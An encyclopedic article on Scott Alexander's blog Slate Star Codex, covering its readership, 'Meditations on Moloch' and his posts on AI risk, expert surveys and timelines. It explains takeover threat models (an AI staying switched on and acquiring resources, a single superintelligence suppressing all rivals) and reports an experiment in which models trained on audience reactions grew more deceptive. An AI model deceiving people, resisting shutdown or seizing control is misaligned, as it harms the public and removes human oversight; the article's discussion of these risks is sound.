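# Slate Star Codex and its essays on AI risk

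## The blog, its author and its readers

Slate Star Codex was a blog about science, medicine, philosophy, politics and the future. Scott Alexander, an American psychiatrist, launched it on 12 February 2013 and wrote it until June 2020, when he deleted it during a dispute with the *New York Times*. The posts later came back online, and he now writes a successor, Astral Codex Ten. The blog was a main meeting place of the rationalist community, a movement concerned with better reasoning and the future of artificial intelligence, and its arguments about the dangers of AI reached many readers in the technology industry.

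The pen name combines the author's first and middle names. The Missing Slate's *Spotlight Site* (2016) calls the blog's title, Slate Star Codex, "very nearly an anagram" of the pen name, since it has one extra *s* and no *n*. Astral Codex Ten is an exact anagram.

AI was only one of the blog's subjects. In the last four months of 2013 Alexander wrote about Freud, apologies, sleep medication and doctors' poor grasp of statistics, and published a list of fictional drugs banned by the FDA. His best-known posts on other subjects include "The Anti-Reactionary FAQ", a critique of the anti-democratic neoreactionary movement; "The Toxoplasma of Rage", on why the most divisive controversies spread furthest; and a March 2020 review of the evidence on face masks. In that review he concluded, against early official guidance, that masks probably did protect the general public under certain conditions.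 By early 2017 he had written about 750 posts. An e-book of the whole blog has more than nine thousand pages.

### From LiveJournal to LessWrong

Before that, from 2006 to 2013, Alexander kept a LiveJournal, an online diary on a site where friends saw one another's entries in chronological order. *Small posts* (DirectedEvolution, 2026) describes the surviving archive, which DirectedEvolution studied partly by reading it and partly with a web scraper and an AI coding tool. Early on, Alexander wrote three to five entries a week. Most were short and personal, about family events, travel and frustrations, though there were also a few logic puzzles and some sarcastic praise for the dictator of Turkmenistan. Friends left about a dozen comments on each entry, sometimes three dozen.

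DirectedEvolution dates two changes in Alexander's writing. Around 2009 Alexander found the forum LessWrong, which affected both his topics and his format. In 2012 he began to post daily, and that year's posts are recognizably structured like his later essays. This is one admirer's impression, not backed by counts. The first date is plausible, since LessWrong opened in February 2009.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, founded LessWrong to teach better reasoning and draw attention to the risks of advanced AI. Its core text was the Sequences, a long series of his essays on probability and the systematic errors of human judgement. EA Forum's *Scott Alexander* records that Alexander posted on LessWrong under the user name Yvain. He became one of LessWrong's most popular writers, and when he started his own blog in 2013, much of the community's attention moved to it.

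### The ideas the blog took for granted

The people who gathered around these two sites make up the rationalist community. In *What is Astral Codex Ten?*, Alexander says that his blog grew out of this community, which he describes as a mostly online subculture whose members try to tell truth from falsehood using probability theory, cognitive science and AI. Its borders are vague, since some people read everything but reject the label, while others accept it but dispute most of what Yudkowsky wrote.

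Many rationalists worried about superintelligence, a mind much more intelligent than any human, usually a hypothetical future AI. Alexander uses "AI risk" to mean the danger that AI smarter than humans does catastrophic harm to humanity. An AI could do such harm without malice. In the community's stock example, the "paperclip maximizer", an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips turns everything within reach, including people, into paperclips or the means of making them. Alignment is the work of preventing such outcomes by making an AI system pursue the goals and values that people intend.

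The difficulty of alignment depends partly on how fast AI improves. In a hard takeoff, AI goes from modest ability to superintelligence within days or months, too fast for society to respond. The usual mechanism is self-improvement, in which a system good enough at AI research redesigns itself, and the improved version, being better at AI research, repeats the process. If progress is slow, engineers can watch early systems fail and repair them. After a hard takeoff they might get no second attempt, so they would have to solve alignment beforehand.

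The best-known statement of these ideas is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom argued that intelligence and goals are independent, so a very capable system could have almost any final goal, including a pointless one. He also argued that most final goals lead to the same intermediate ones, because a system can achieve more of almost any goal if it stays switched on, keeps its goals intact and acquires resources. A system far enough ahead of everyone else could then override human wishes without being especially hostile to humans. The book came out about a year and a half after Slate Star Codex began, and Alexander's posts on AI use much of its vocabulary.

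Effective altruism is a separate movement with many of the same members. Its followers use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good, and give money or choose careers accordingly. The name dates from 2011. Favoured causes include global health, animal welfare and threats to human survival, such as AI. In LessWrong's 2016 survey, 21.7% of respondents called themselves effective altruists.

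### Essays, comments and the blogroll

A typical post was a long essay, often a review of a book or of the scientific literature on some question. Alexander also published collections of links and, occasionally, fiction. Some posts began with an "epistemic status", a note on how confident he was in what followed. He similarly opened *SSC Survey 2017 Results* (2017) by warning that he had not really double-checked the calculations, that some might be wrong, and that anyone who cared about accuracy should download the data.

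That post also shows how he handled evidence. Before looking at the answers, he wrote down three guesses. One was that people who had taken SSRIs, a common class of antidepressant, in childhood or puberty would be more likely to be asexual. Of the 435 respondents who had started the drugs young, 9% were asexual, compared with 6% of the other 4,490. He judged that the difference was too likely to be chance (p was about 0.1) and reported that his hypothesis was wrong. He also admitted that he had merged the age groups after finding more categories than he had realized he had, which breaks the rules of the exercise, and he called the change "ignoble".

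Readers wrote a good deal of what appeared on the blog. They commented under each essay and could start their own conversations in open threads, which were posts with no set topic. When Slate Star Codex's *Open Thread 155* appeared, around the start of June 2020, a visible thread went up every two weeks and hidden ones twice a week. Alexander invited people to post about anything, but asked them to avoid hot-button political and social topics in the visible thread. At the top he recommended comments from earlier discussions: a history of the humour site Cracked with contributions from a former writer, a reader's report from the protests in Washington, and a debate about whether the medieval church should have baptized a tribe of dog-headed people. The thread drew about 860 comments, on subjects including viruses, hydroponics, oatmeal fried in egg and the 1980 uprising in Gwangju, South Korea.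 The blog also had its own Reddit forum, a podcast and, during the pandemic, online meetups.

Few readers commented often. Of the 5,335 respondents to the 2017 Slate Star Codex survey for whom Alexander had data, only 54 said they commented once a week and 45 many times a week. The survey asked respondents to place themselves on a political scale from 1 (left) to 10 (right), with a midpoint of 5.5. Those who never commented averaged 4.5, and the most frequent commenters averaged 6.3. Overall, 58.9% of respondents were clearly left of centre and 31.9% right of it. Judging the readership by its most frequent commenters would therefore have placed it too far to the right, although an average from 45 people is not very reliable. About 80% of respondents said that bias in the comments did not bother them.

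Slate Star Codex also had a blogroll, a list of other sites worth reading. In the same open thread, Alexander announced that he had replaced the old blogroll with one that was "less Borgesian, more actually useful", and said he hoped it would help people discover new writers. "Borgesian" refers to Jorge Luis Borges, the Argentine author of stories about labyrinths and imaginary books. The first commenter, who loved Borges, asked how to recover the deleted references.

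### Who read it

Alexander's reader surveys are the best evidence on the audience. About 5,500 people answered in early 2017. The number rose to 8,171 in *SSC Survey Results 2019* and was 8,043 in *SSC Survey Results 2020*. *2022 Survey Results* reports that responses to LessWrong's own surveys rose from 166 in 2009 to 1,636 in 2013 and 3,083 in 2016, then fell to about 300 in 2017 and 61 in 2020. Response counts depend heavily on how hard the organisers promote a survey, so these figures exaggerate any decline of LessWrong. They still suggest that by 2017 Alexander could reach more of the community through his blog than the forum could.

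The survey counts are a minimum for the readership, since most readers of any blog ignore its surveys. The answers are harder to interpret, because people who volunteer to fill in a long survey are probably more devoted to the blog than the average visitor, and nobody checked what they wrote. One respondent in 2017 reported scoring 1,650 on a college entrance test with a maximum of 1,600. Another said in 2020 that they had answered a question the wrong way round on a phone.

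With that caution, the 2017 respondents were young (30.6 on average) and had a median income of $57,000, a figure that includes students and the unemployed. They reported an average IQ of 138.5, which would put the typical reader above the 99th percentile. Several commenters doubted this, and one suspected that people with ordinary scores had skipped the question. Alexander replied that the IQ figures matched respondents' college entrance test scores, and that in an earlier survey, people who had been tested by a psychologist had scored no better or worse than the rest. Neither reply fully addresses this suspicion, since people with ordinary scores may skip every question about scores.

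Readers' politics also differed greatly from the general public's. A commenter under the 2020 Slate Star Codex survey results compared readers' preferences for the Democratic presidential nomination with national polls. Andrew Yang, an entrepreneur who campaigned for a universal basic income, had 26% among readers and 4% nationally, while Joe Biden had 6% and 28%. As the commenter noted, the polls covered likely Democratic voters and the survey covered everyone, so the figures are not strictly comparable. That difference alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

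The 2017 reader survey included a question about how concerned readers were about superintelligent AI as a threat to humanity. The first person to comment on the Slate Star Codex results was surprised by "the middling results on AI risk". One commenter's impression of the results is weak evidence, but it counts against the idea that the blog reached only people who were already convinced of the risk.

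In a post read out on the SSC Podcast (2021), Alexander named the tech industry first among the groups in which he had many readers, followed by science, but he gave no percentages. In 2017 he had left a few reported incomes of around $10 million in his data because he knew that some big venture capitalists read the blog. The most prominent endorsement came from Sam Altman, the co-founder and chief executive of OpenAI. The *New York Times* reported in 2021 that Altman had praised the blog as essential reading among "the people inventing the future" in the industry. His remark shows that the head of a leading AI company admired the blog, but not how many people below him read it or acted on it.

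The evidence that the blog influenced effective altruism is firmer. In *EA Survey 2017 Series How Do People Get Into EA*, Mulcahy, Barnett and Hurford asked people who identified with the movement how they had first heard of it. Slate Star Codex came fourth, behind personal contact, LessWrong and a combined category of other books, articles and blog posts, and just ahead of the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. Mulcahy and colleagues warn that the wording of the questions limits what the answers can show, and that respondents were recalling something that might have happened long before. The survey also missed everyone who read about the movement on the blog and decided against it. In *EA Survey 2022*, smaller shares of respondents named Slate Star Codex (counted together with its successor) and LessWrong as their first source, while the share naming 80,000 Hours had risen to 13.5%.

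Readers' donations show that their conversion to effective altruism was only partial. Among employed respondents to the 2017 Slate Star Codex survey, the median donation to charity was 0.7% of income, which Alexander found "very disappointing". But 358 of the roughly 3,500 people with usable data gave 10% or more, the share that effective altruists often pledge.

Alexander also experimented on his readers, once to test whether essays about AI risk change people's minds. The 2020 survey included a set of games with a real prize, and the one he drew at random was a prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. He picked a respondent, found another with similar answers to serve as a "clone", and compared their choices. One had cooperated and the other had defected. According to the Slate Star Codex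 results, the defector won the whole prize and had entered under a code phrase that punned on the paperclip maximizer.

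## The argument of "Meditations on Moloch"

The prisoner's dilemma is also the first of fourteen examples that Alexander (2014) used in *Meditations on Moloch* to explain how a society can keep arrangements that all its members hate. He published the essay on 30 July 2014. The title comes from Allen Ginsberg's poem "Howl", in which Moloch, an ancient god of child sacrifice, stands for the armies, prisons and factories of modern civilization. Many commentators take Ginsberg's Moloch to be capitalism. Alexander found that reading too narrow and used the name for competition in general. He argued that competition will eventually destroy everything people value unless a superintelligence that shares human values stops it.

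### Why a hated system lasts

Alexander begins with an imaginary country that has two rules. Everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day, and everyone must join in killing anyone who breaks a rule, criticizes one or fails to enforce one. Nobody likes the system and there is no dictator, but each citizen obeys and enforces the rules because the others would kill anyone who didn't. They would be free if they all stopped at once, but no one can safely stop first.

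He admits that the case is contrived. It is also fragile, because people who trust their families could agree to ignore the rules, and the agreement could spread between households. His other cases are meant to be sturdier. He calls them multipolar traps, situations in which competitors each gain by giving up something they all value, so they all end up worse off.

In ten of the essay's fourteen examples, competition is intense. Rats on an island breed until food runs short, and those that give up art to spend more time foraging outbreed those that don't. Families take on a second job to outbid each other for houses near good schools, and end up with the same houses and less time at home. The other eight are the prisoner's dilemma, an auction whose rules lead people to pay ten dollars for one dollar, fish farms on a polluted lake, sweatshops, the spread of agriculture, arms races, cancer,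 and governments that cut taxes and regulations to attract business.

In the other four, competition is too weak to ruin anyone, but nobody can improve matters alone. Employers use college degrees to choose among applicants, so students need degrees whether or not they learn anything. Journals and scientists would both benefit from stricter methods, but whoever adopted them first would publish duller results. Politicians who cut subsidies to corporations risk losing donations. Members of Congress please their own districts at the country's expense. Alexander illustrates this by comparing Congress's 9% approval rating with the 62% approval that local representatives get from people who know who their representative is.

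He draws a general rule from these cases. When competitors for some prize can gain an advantage by sacrificing another value, those who do so prosper, and the rest must copy them or disappear. Once everyone has made the sacrifice, nobody is ahead any more, but the value is gone.

The examples fit this rule unevenly because they mix two mechanisms, incentives and selection. The fish farmers understand their situation and respond to incentives, so changing the incentives would change what they do. Rats and cancer cells cannot understand their situation or make agreements, and their populations change because some variants multiply faster. The auction differs from both, since a bidder who knew how it would go could stay out. Alexander's pessimism about the far future rests mostly on selection, while most of his evidence about present-day institutions concerns incentives, which people have some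 power to change.

### The fish farms

The lake example comes from an older piece by Alexander, which he reposted as *[REPOST] The Non-Libertarian FAQ* (2017) with a warning that it no longer completely reflected his views. The piece argues against the belief that free markets always do better than governments. In the example, a thousand companies each run one fish farm on a lake. Each would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but the waste from each farm lowers every farm's earnings by $1, so if they all pollute, none of them earns anything. A filter that removes one farm's waste costs $300 a month.

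If *m* farms filter, the other 1,000 − *m* each cost every farm $1. Each farm then earns 1,000 − (1,000 − *m*) = *m* dollars before paying for a filter. A farm with a filter therefore earns *m* − 300 dollars, and a farm without one earns *m*.

| Farms that filter | Each of them earns | Each other farm earns | All farms together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $700 | – | $700,000 |
| 999 | $699 | $999 | $699,300 |
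| 600 | $300 | $600 | $420,000 |
| 301 | $1 | $301 | $210,700 |
| 0 | – | $0 | $0 |

A farm that unplugs its filter saves $300 a month and loses $1 to its own waste, so it gains $299 however many others are filtering. Its waste also costs the other 999 farms $1 each, so the farms together lose $700 a month. In Alexander's telling, a farmer named Steve quits first and earns $999 while his neighbours earn $699, and they copy him. Once more than 300 farms have quit, even the quitters earn less than the $700 they had when everyone filtered. Once fewer than 300 still filter, those farms lose money every month, and any that keep filtering eventually go bankrupt.

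Steve then proposes a pact. Any pact of more than 300 farms is better for its members than no pact, since *m* − 300 is above zero. With 301 members, each earns $1 instead of nothing, while the 699 outsiders each earn $301 without contributing. Every farm therefore wants a pact to exist but would rather stay out of it. A farmer named Mike stays out, the members notice his profits, and the pact collapses.

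Alexander's remedy is for Steve to declare himself King of the Lake and threaten force against anyone who doesn't filter. Any penalty above $299 a month would be enough. Dividing the lake into private plots, a common libertarian proposal, would not help, because waste drifts across the boundaries. *[REPOST] The Non-Libertarian FAQ* counters the objection that real farmers would keep a pact that benefits them all by citing the northern cod fishery off Canada, which collapsed because no crew wanted to leave fish for its rivals. This example shows that such failures happen on a ruinous scale, but not how often they happen.

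### Four restraints and what technology does to them

If the general rule had no exceptions, everyone would already live at bare subsistence. Alexander names four things that prevent this and argues that technology weakens each of them.

One is excess resources. When a dead whale sinks to the sea floor, the first animals to find it feast until their numbers catch up with the food. Alexander thinks humanity is living through such a period, in which people can afford art and philosophy without being outcompeted. Birth rates in rich countries are now below replacement level, which suggests the period could last a long time. But he argues that minds running on computers could copy themselves as fast as they could get hardware, and would soon use up any surplus.

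Physical limits also stop some races early. A slave owner who starves his workers gets less work out of them, so cruelty becomes unprofitable at some point. But technology could remove such limits, since stimulants could replace sleep, satellite tracking could prevent escape, and robots don't need food or rest.

The third restraint is that competition often happens to reward what people want. An Ethiopian coffee plantation must please its American customers and pay enough to attract workers, however ruthless its owners are. Alexander stresses how easily this link breaks. If a pesticide raises yields but secretly makes customers ill, the plantation will use it, because its goal is sales rather than its customers' welfare. If a robot picks coffee more cheaply, the owners no longer need to care what workers want. Once robots do every job better than people, people no longer matter to the market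 as workers or, since they earn no wages, as customers. Democracy has the same weakness, since politicians can win votes with better propaganda instead of better policy.

Batu El and James Zou tested a version of this step in *Moloch's Bargain* (2025). They had language models write sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts for simulated audiences, then trained the models on the audiences' reactions. Sales rose by 6.3%, and deceptive marketing by 14.0%. In the election task, a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric. On social media, engagement rose by 7.5% and disinformation by 188.6%. This happened even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. The experiment supports Alexander's claim that competing for people's approval can reward deceiving them. But the audiences were also language models, and nobody in the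 simulation could sue, check facts or stop buying from a seller who had lied before. El and Zou also didn't test whether honest competitors go out of business, or anything about superintelligence.

Alexander trusts coordination more than any other restraint. He defines it as agreements plus a way to enforce them, which covers much more than government. Students who shun cheaters, for example, are also enforcing a rule. Technology helps people coordinate by letting them organize over the internet, but it also creates markets that no authority can trace or stop. He expects civilization to regret these markets after a few disasters with biological or nuclear weapons. Coordination also works only if those who enforce the rules have most of the power, which they would not have against a superintelligence.

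### One gardener

Alexander sees two ways for this to end if nobody intervenes. One is a superintelligence with a worthless goal, such as the paperclip maximizer. The other comes from the economist Robin Hanson, who has described a future economy of emulated humans, or human minds copied onto computers. If such minds can edit themselves, competition favours those that delete whatever doesn't help them compete, starting with love and art and perhaps ending with consciousness. Alexander borrows Bostrom's picture of the result, a society full of technological marvels with nobody to enjoy them.

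Some neoreactionaries wanted a strictly ordered society that would wall itself off from competitive pressures. Alexander admires their diagnosis but rejects their plan, because foreign armies and companies would go on competing with the walled society until it copied them or lost. He concludes that only a "Gardener over the entire universe" can stop this competition everywhere. He thinks superintelligence makes such a gardener possible, because self-improvement could put one system so far ahead that it could suppress all rivals for good. If that system shared human values, those values would be safe from competition.

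This last step depends on a hard takeoff with a single winner. Alexander acknowledges this, writing that people would be "super-doomed" if several competing systems improved at the same speed. A slow takeoff would probably leave many AI systems of similar power, and by his reasoning they would keep sacrificing values to stay ahead of each other. In the essay, Alexander treats a fast takeoff as likely enough to rely on, but gives little argument for it beyond the idea of self-improvement. The speed of takeoff also matters in his later post "Should AI Be Open?".

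A single machine ruler may not be the only way out of multipolar traps. Alexander grants that a truly effective world government would soon end international arms races. Several superintelligences might also coordinate better than people do. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith notes that Yudkowsky generally expects sufficiently rational agents to avoid such traps. If Yudkowsky is right, a world with many powerful AI systems need not fall into them, although the systems' agreements might leave humans out.

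### Norms, contracts and a little altruism

Alexander answered some critics in a follow-up post, "Misperceptions on Moloch". Many critics think he underrates ordinary cooperation. They point out that in most real dilemmas, people meet again, remember who cheated and care somewhat about each other. Even prisoners often cooperate when experimenters put them in a prisoner's dilemma. Countries have cut their nuclear stockpiles, and some have no army.

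When there are only two farms, each can strongly deter the other from unplugging its filter by threatening to do the same. On a lake of a thousand, the threat is weak, because a farm that retaliates against Mike costs him only $1 a month and does the same damage to 998 innocent neighbours. Mild altruism wouldn't keep the filters running either. A farmer who valued a neighbour's dollar at five cents would count about $50 of benefit to others from his filter, against the $299 he could gain by unplugging it. He would have to value each neighbour's dollar at about 30 cents before filtering made sense to him.

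The farmers would do better with a contract that takes effect only if everyone signs, enforced by a court that fines anyone who breaks it. Each then chooses between $700 with the contract and nothing without it, so each has reason to sign. One stubborn owner could still demand payment for his signature. If the others went ahead without him, they would earn $699 each and he would earn $999, so each of them might try to be the stubborn one. The contract also relies on a court that can impose fines, which is exactly what Alexander means by coordination. The remaining dispute is over how much of a state people need in order to coordinate. Economists have long worked on that question, with tools such as pollution taxes and tradable rights, and readers with economic training complained that the essay's admirers seemed unaware of this work.

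A deeper disagreement is over whether history supports the argument. Competition has shaped life for about four billion years, and it produced creatures who value art and love. A simple race to the bottom would also lead all countries to cut taxes and regulation to the minimum, which has not happened. Alexander can answer that his four restraints were in force all that time and that he is predicting what happens when they fail. This answer is consistent, but it means we can learn little from the past about whether he is right.

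Other critics accept that competition will change what our descendants value, but don't think this is terrible. If people came to communicate mostly in writing and lost interest in music, they might enjoy other arts as much. Alexander presumably doesn't want to preserve today's taste in songs, but he never says which values must stay the same and which may drift. If moderate drift is acceptable, the case for a gardener is much weaker, because we could lose everything in a failed attempt to build one.

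### Kings and Stalin

Before he turns to AI, Alexander considers monarchy. He suggests that a king has already won every competition and is therefore free to act for the good of the whole. Several readers objected that kings compete constantly, because they face rivals at court and abroad and must reward the generals and officials who keep them in power. This objection seems right about kings, but it has less force against a superintelligence that needs no supporters and has no rivals. However, such a ruler would also be free of the pressures that sometimes restrain bad kings.

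Alexander wrote that central control can solve every coordination problem, "but then you risk Stalin", while complete freedom from authority leaves people in every trap that competition can create. At that point in the essay, he called the choice a really hard problem without taking a side.

In a passage headed "Moloch and Stalin", Carlsmith argues that Alexander ends the essay by accepting a substantial risk of a tyranny like Stalin's, because he wants to install a gardener over the whole universe and calls this the only way. Carlsmith shares the worry about AI and doesn't claim that central control is always wrong. He thinks it should be illegal to build bioweapons in a basement, and that the same logic may extend to AI. But he is troubled by a picture of the world as a set of agents with different goals competing for power. In that picture, the only thing wrong with an AI that seizes everything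 is its goals, and a human group that did the same with good goals would have done nothing wrong. Checks and balances, pluralism and individual rights exist largely because people have learned to distrust anyone who reasons this way about their own power.

Alexander's best defence is that his gardener, unlike Stalin, would share human values. But humans disagree about values, and the essay gives no method for choosing among them or for building them into a machine. A mistake in either step would be permanent, because the gardener exists to prevent anything from ever competing with it.

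## The posts on AI risk and expert opinion

The case for a gardener matters only if superintelligence is a real prospect. In 2015 several journalists wrote that the people who built AI did not think so. *Popular Science* reported that "genuine" researchers were not worried about superintelligence, now or in the future. The news site Fusion presented Andrew Ng, who had built AI at Google and Baidu, as exasperated by the fears of Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking. The writer Ramez Naam asked what AI researchers thought of the risk and, in Alexander's view, quoted the same few sceptics as everyone else.

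Alexander answered them in May 2015 with *AI Researchers On AI Risk*. He complained that the standard of proof kept rising. When he first took an interest, around 2007, people told him to come back once someone other than internet cranks believed in the danger. After Musk, Hawking and Bill Gates said they were concerned, the same people wanted to hear from real experts.

### The counter-list

Alexander included only full professors with highly cited papers and respected scientists at large companies. Each had to work in AI or machine learning and have made several strong statements about extreme risk from superintelligence, a near-term singularity (a point at which machines design ever better machines and humans can no longer predict progress), or both. Ten living researchers qualified.

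| Researcher | Position or background in 2015 | View that Alexander cited |
|---|---|---|
| Stuart Russell | Berkeley; co-author of the standard AI textbook | Capable machines with the wrong values could cause "species-ending problems" |
| David McAllester | Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago | Machines will inevitably learn to improve themselves, which is very dangerous |
| Hans Moravec | Formerly Carnegie Mellon; robotics | Robots will surpass people by 2050 and are humanity's heirs |
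| Shane Legg | Co-founder of DeepMind | A superintelligent machine would come close to absolute power |
| Steve Omohundro | Formerly University of Illinois | Advanced AI systems will share certain basic drives, some of them dangerous |
| Murray Shanahan | Imperial College London | The step from human-level AI to superintelligence could be very fast |
| Marcus Hutter | Australian National University | Competing software agents could drive a technological explosion this century |
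| Jürgen Schmidhuber | University of Lugano; neural networks | Russell's concerns "seem reasonable" |
| Richard Sutton | University of Alberta; reinforcement learning | Human-level AI will not be under human control |
| Andrew Davison | Imperial College London; robot vision | Superhuman AI may be 20 to 30 years away |

Alexander also cited two computing pioneers who had died by then. Alan Turing expected machines to take control at some stage, and I. J. Good predicted that self-improving machines would cause an "intelligence explosion".

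The list mixes worried people with enthusiasts such as Moravec, who welcomed intelligent robots, because believing in the singularity was enough to qualify. Alexander took his account of Moravec's and Shanahan's views from Amazon's descriptions of their books. The list refutes the claim that no serious researcher expected superintelligence, but it is weaker evidence that serious researchers feared it, and ten names cannot show what a typical researcher thought.

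Alexander cited a 2014 survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom. On average, the researchers who replied expected a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075. Alexander warned that people who took the idea seriously may have been more likely to respond. Two years later he added that the sample included attendees of "wackier" conferences, and that a subgroup from a list of the top 100 researchers had given a later date, 2050.

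### How far sceptics and believers agreed

Alexander did not want his list to look like one side of a feud. He wrote that the sceptics kept arguing that human-level AI was nowhere in sight and that a ban on AI research would be idiotic. The leaders of the AI risk movement agreed with both points. Both camps wanted "a couple of bright people" to start on the early parts of the problem, and neither wanted anyone to panic.

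Alexander's best example was Yann LeCun, the head of Facebook's AI lab and probably the most vocal sceptic. LeCun had said the singularity was so distant that people could write science fiction about it, but he also wanted ethics panels and precautions even for a remote and unlikely danger. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft thought the stakes justified some effort even if the chance was small. Among those worried about AI risk, Bostrom and Luke Muehlhauser, the outgoing director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expected human-level AI significantly later than the surveyed scientists did.

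These quotations show that leading sceptics would not have opposed some early research. It is less clear how much they wanted or how soon. Alexander conceded that there was serious disagreement about urgency, which he attributed mostly to whether people expected a hard takeoff. He also saw little sign that most researchers had understood this possibility. Naam had quoted an expert who felt safe because computers would not create their own goals, but Bostrom worried that they would pursue badly chosen goals that people had given them.

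A commenter called Harald K doubted that researchers' opinions counted for much, because optimists are more likely to enter the field. He compared them to astrophysicists who believe in life on Mars. Alexander replied that people could say this as long as they did not also dismiss outsiders as ignorant, because dismissing both groups would leave no one to trust. Another commenter, Steve Johnson, said that both groups might really be untrustworthy, for different reasons. That is logically correct, but it also leaves the sceptics with no expert opinion to cite. Harald K's objection works better against predictions that AI will succeed than against warnings that it is dangerous, since enthusiasm for a field is unlikely to make people call it a threat. He also doubted that anyone expected existing methods simply to scale up, though much of the progress since then has come from doing roughly that.

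The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, took up Alexander's thesis within days. In *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI*, published on the institute's website, Krakovna (2015) concluded that researchers agreed that "hype is bad and research into potential risks is good".

Eight years later the same institute asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Russell signed the letter and LeCun rejected it. Yudkowsky thought it too weak and wanted governments to shut down large training runs indefinitely. In October 2025 the institute called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. People inside the companies have also worried about speed. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on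 its own*, by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, mentions a petition called "Pacing the Frontier" that 394 OpenAI employees signed.

Half of the thesis survives. Few people on either side object to safety research, but the two sides no longer agree in opposing bans. That agreement probably depended on both sides believing that superintelligence was decades away, so that nobody had to choose between research and restraint.

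### Eighty years and 125 years

In a 2017 Slate Star Codex post, Alexander examined a larger survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, who had approached 1,634 researchers from major AI conferences and received 352 replies. Some of the answers support the picture he gave in 2015. Of the respondents, 70% thought a plain version of Russell's argument pointed to at least a moderately important problem, and 47% wanted society to give AI safety research more priority, while 11% wanted less. But only 5% ranked the problem among the most important in the field, and 63% thought working on it now was less valuable than working on other things.

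Alexander estimated that about 14% of the experts believed AI might arrive soon, explode in intelligence and turn hostile. He multiplied three shares (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.7), which assumes the three beliefs are independent, and he admitted that he lacked the individual answers to check this. The first share is generous, because it counts everyone who gave even a 10% chance of above-human AI within ten years.

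The experts' predicted dates depended to a strange degree on how the question was worded. They gave a 50% chance that machines could do "every task" better and more cheaply than people by 2062, but when asked about any occupation, they gave the same chance by 2139, 77 years later. Grace's team had included both versions to test the effect of wording.

Alexander noticed another inconsistency. The respondents expected AI research to take about 80 years to automate, longer than any other occupation listed, yet they expected the automation of all jobs to take about 125 years. If AI research is the hardest job to automate, the extra 45 years are hard to explain. They are even harder to explain if machines that do AI research can improve themselves, since the remaining jobs should then be automated quickly. Alexander wondered whether the respondents had an unlisted job in mind, had reacted to the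 wording, or had misunderstood the question.

Some of the gap may be justified, because full automation has to wait for the slowest of many jobs, and nobody knows which that will be. If two jobs each have an independent 50% chance of being automated within 80 years, the chance that both will be is only 25%. But the same reasoning makes the 2062 answer harder to defend, because "every task" includes AI research, which the experts expected to be automated around 2097. Alexander wrote that "everything they say contradicts each other and quite often themselves". He concluded only that nobody should be confident about AI timelines, including people who rule out human-level AI before 2050.

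Some of the shorter forecasts have already failed. The experts expected AI to write high-school essays in about ten years, but students were handing in ChatGPT's work within six. Recent forecasters have also underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, the people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events, had underestimated it more than AI experts had, while the heads of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic.

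Current estimates still differ widely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from June 2026, the median expert gave 2050 for AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, and the median superforecaster gave 2047. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. By their definition, a company with such AIs would rather keep only them as researchers than have the world's best human team without AI. Lifland and colleagues, whose group produced the scenario "AI 2027", moved their dates earlier because of an estimate that Anthropic is now progressing at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

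| Forecast | Milestone | Central date |
|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2014 | AI that does most professions as well as a typical person | 2040 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2017 | AI that does every task better and more cheaply than people | 2062 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2017 | Machines that could do any occupation better and more cheaply | 2139 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | AI that beats top professionals in mainly non-physical jobs, if this happens by 2100 | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) |
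| Lifland and colleagues, 2026 | AI that makes human AI researchers unnecessary | 2027 |

These questions differ too much for the table to show a trend. The 2017 respondents had to consider jobs such as plumbing and surgery, which the institute's panel could ignore. The institute's dates also assume that the milestone arrives this century, which the median superforecaster thought 80% likely, so an even chance by 2047 on that assumption is about a 40% chance overall. The forecasts differ most clearly on AI research itself, which the 2017 experts expected to be the last job machines would take over and which Lifland and colleagues expect them to take over next year.

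### Should AI be open?

The speed of progress also decides whether AI should be shared openly, a question Alexander took up in December 2015, six days after OpenAI launched. Its co-chairs, Musk and Sam Altman, had promised to make its work available to everyone so that no single company would control the only powerful AI. An interviewer asked whether this would help a "Dr. Evil". Altman answered that most people are good, and that their many AIs would restrain the occasional bad one.

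In *Should AI Be Open?*, Alexander accepted this reasoning for a world in which AI improves slowly and does what its owners want. In that world, the main danger is the owner, and sharing the technology keeps any one person from gaining too much power. But he thought Musk and Altman had taken for granted that AI could be controlled. He wrote that he would "cry tears of joy and declare victory" if the first superintelligence obeyed anybody at all, even Dr. Evil.

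Alexander imagined a race between Dr. Good, who tests his AI until he is confident that it is safe, and Dr. Amoral, who wants to finish first. If they are otherwise evenly matched, Dr. Amoral wins because he saves time by skipping the tests. The hope is that the best researchers will join Dr. Good and give him a lead. But if Dr. Good publishes his designs, he loses that lead, because Dr. Amoral can download them and switch the system on while Dr. Good is still testing. The most careless person in the world then determines how soon the AI is switched on. If a hard takeoff follows, the many good AIs that Altman expects to stop a bad one will not exist yet.

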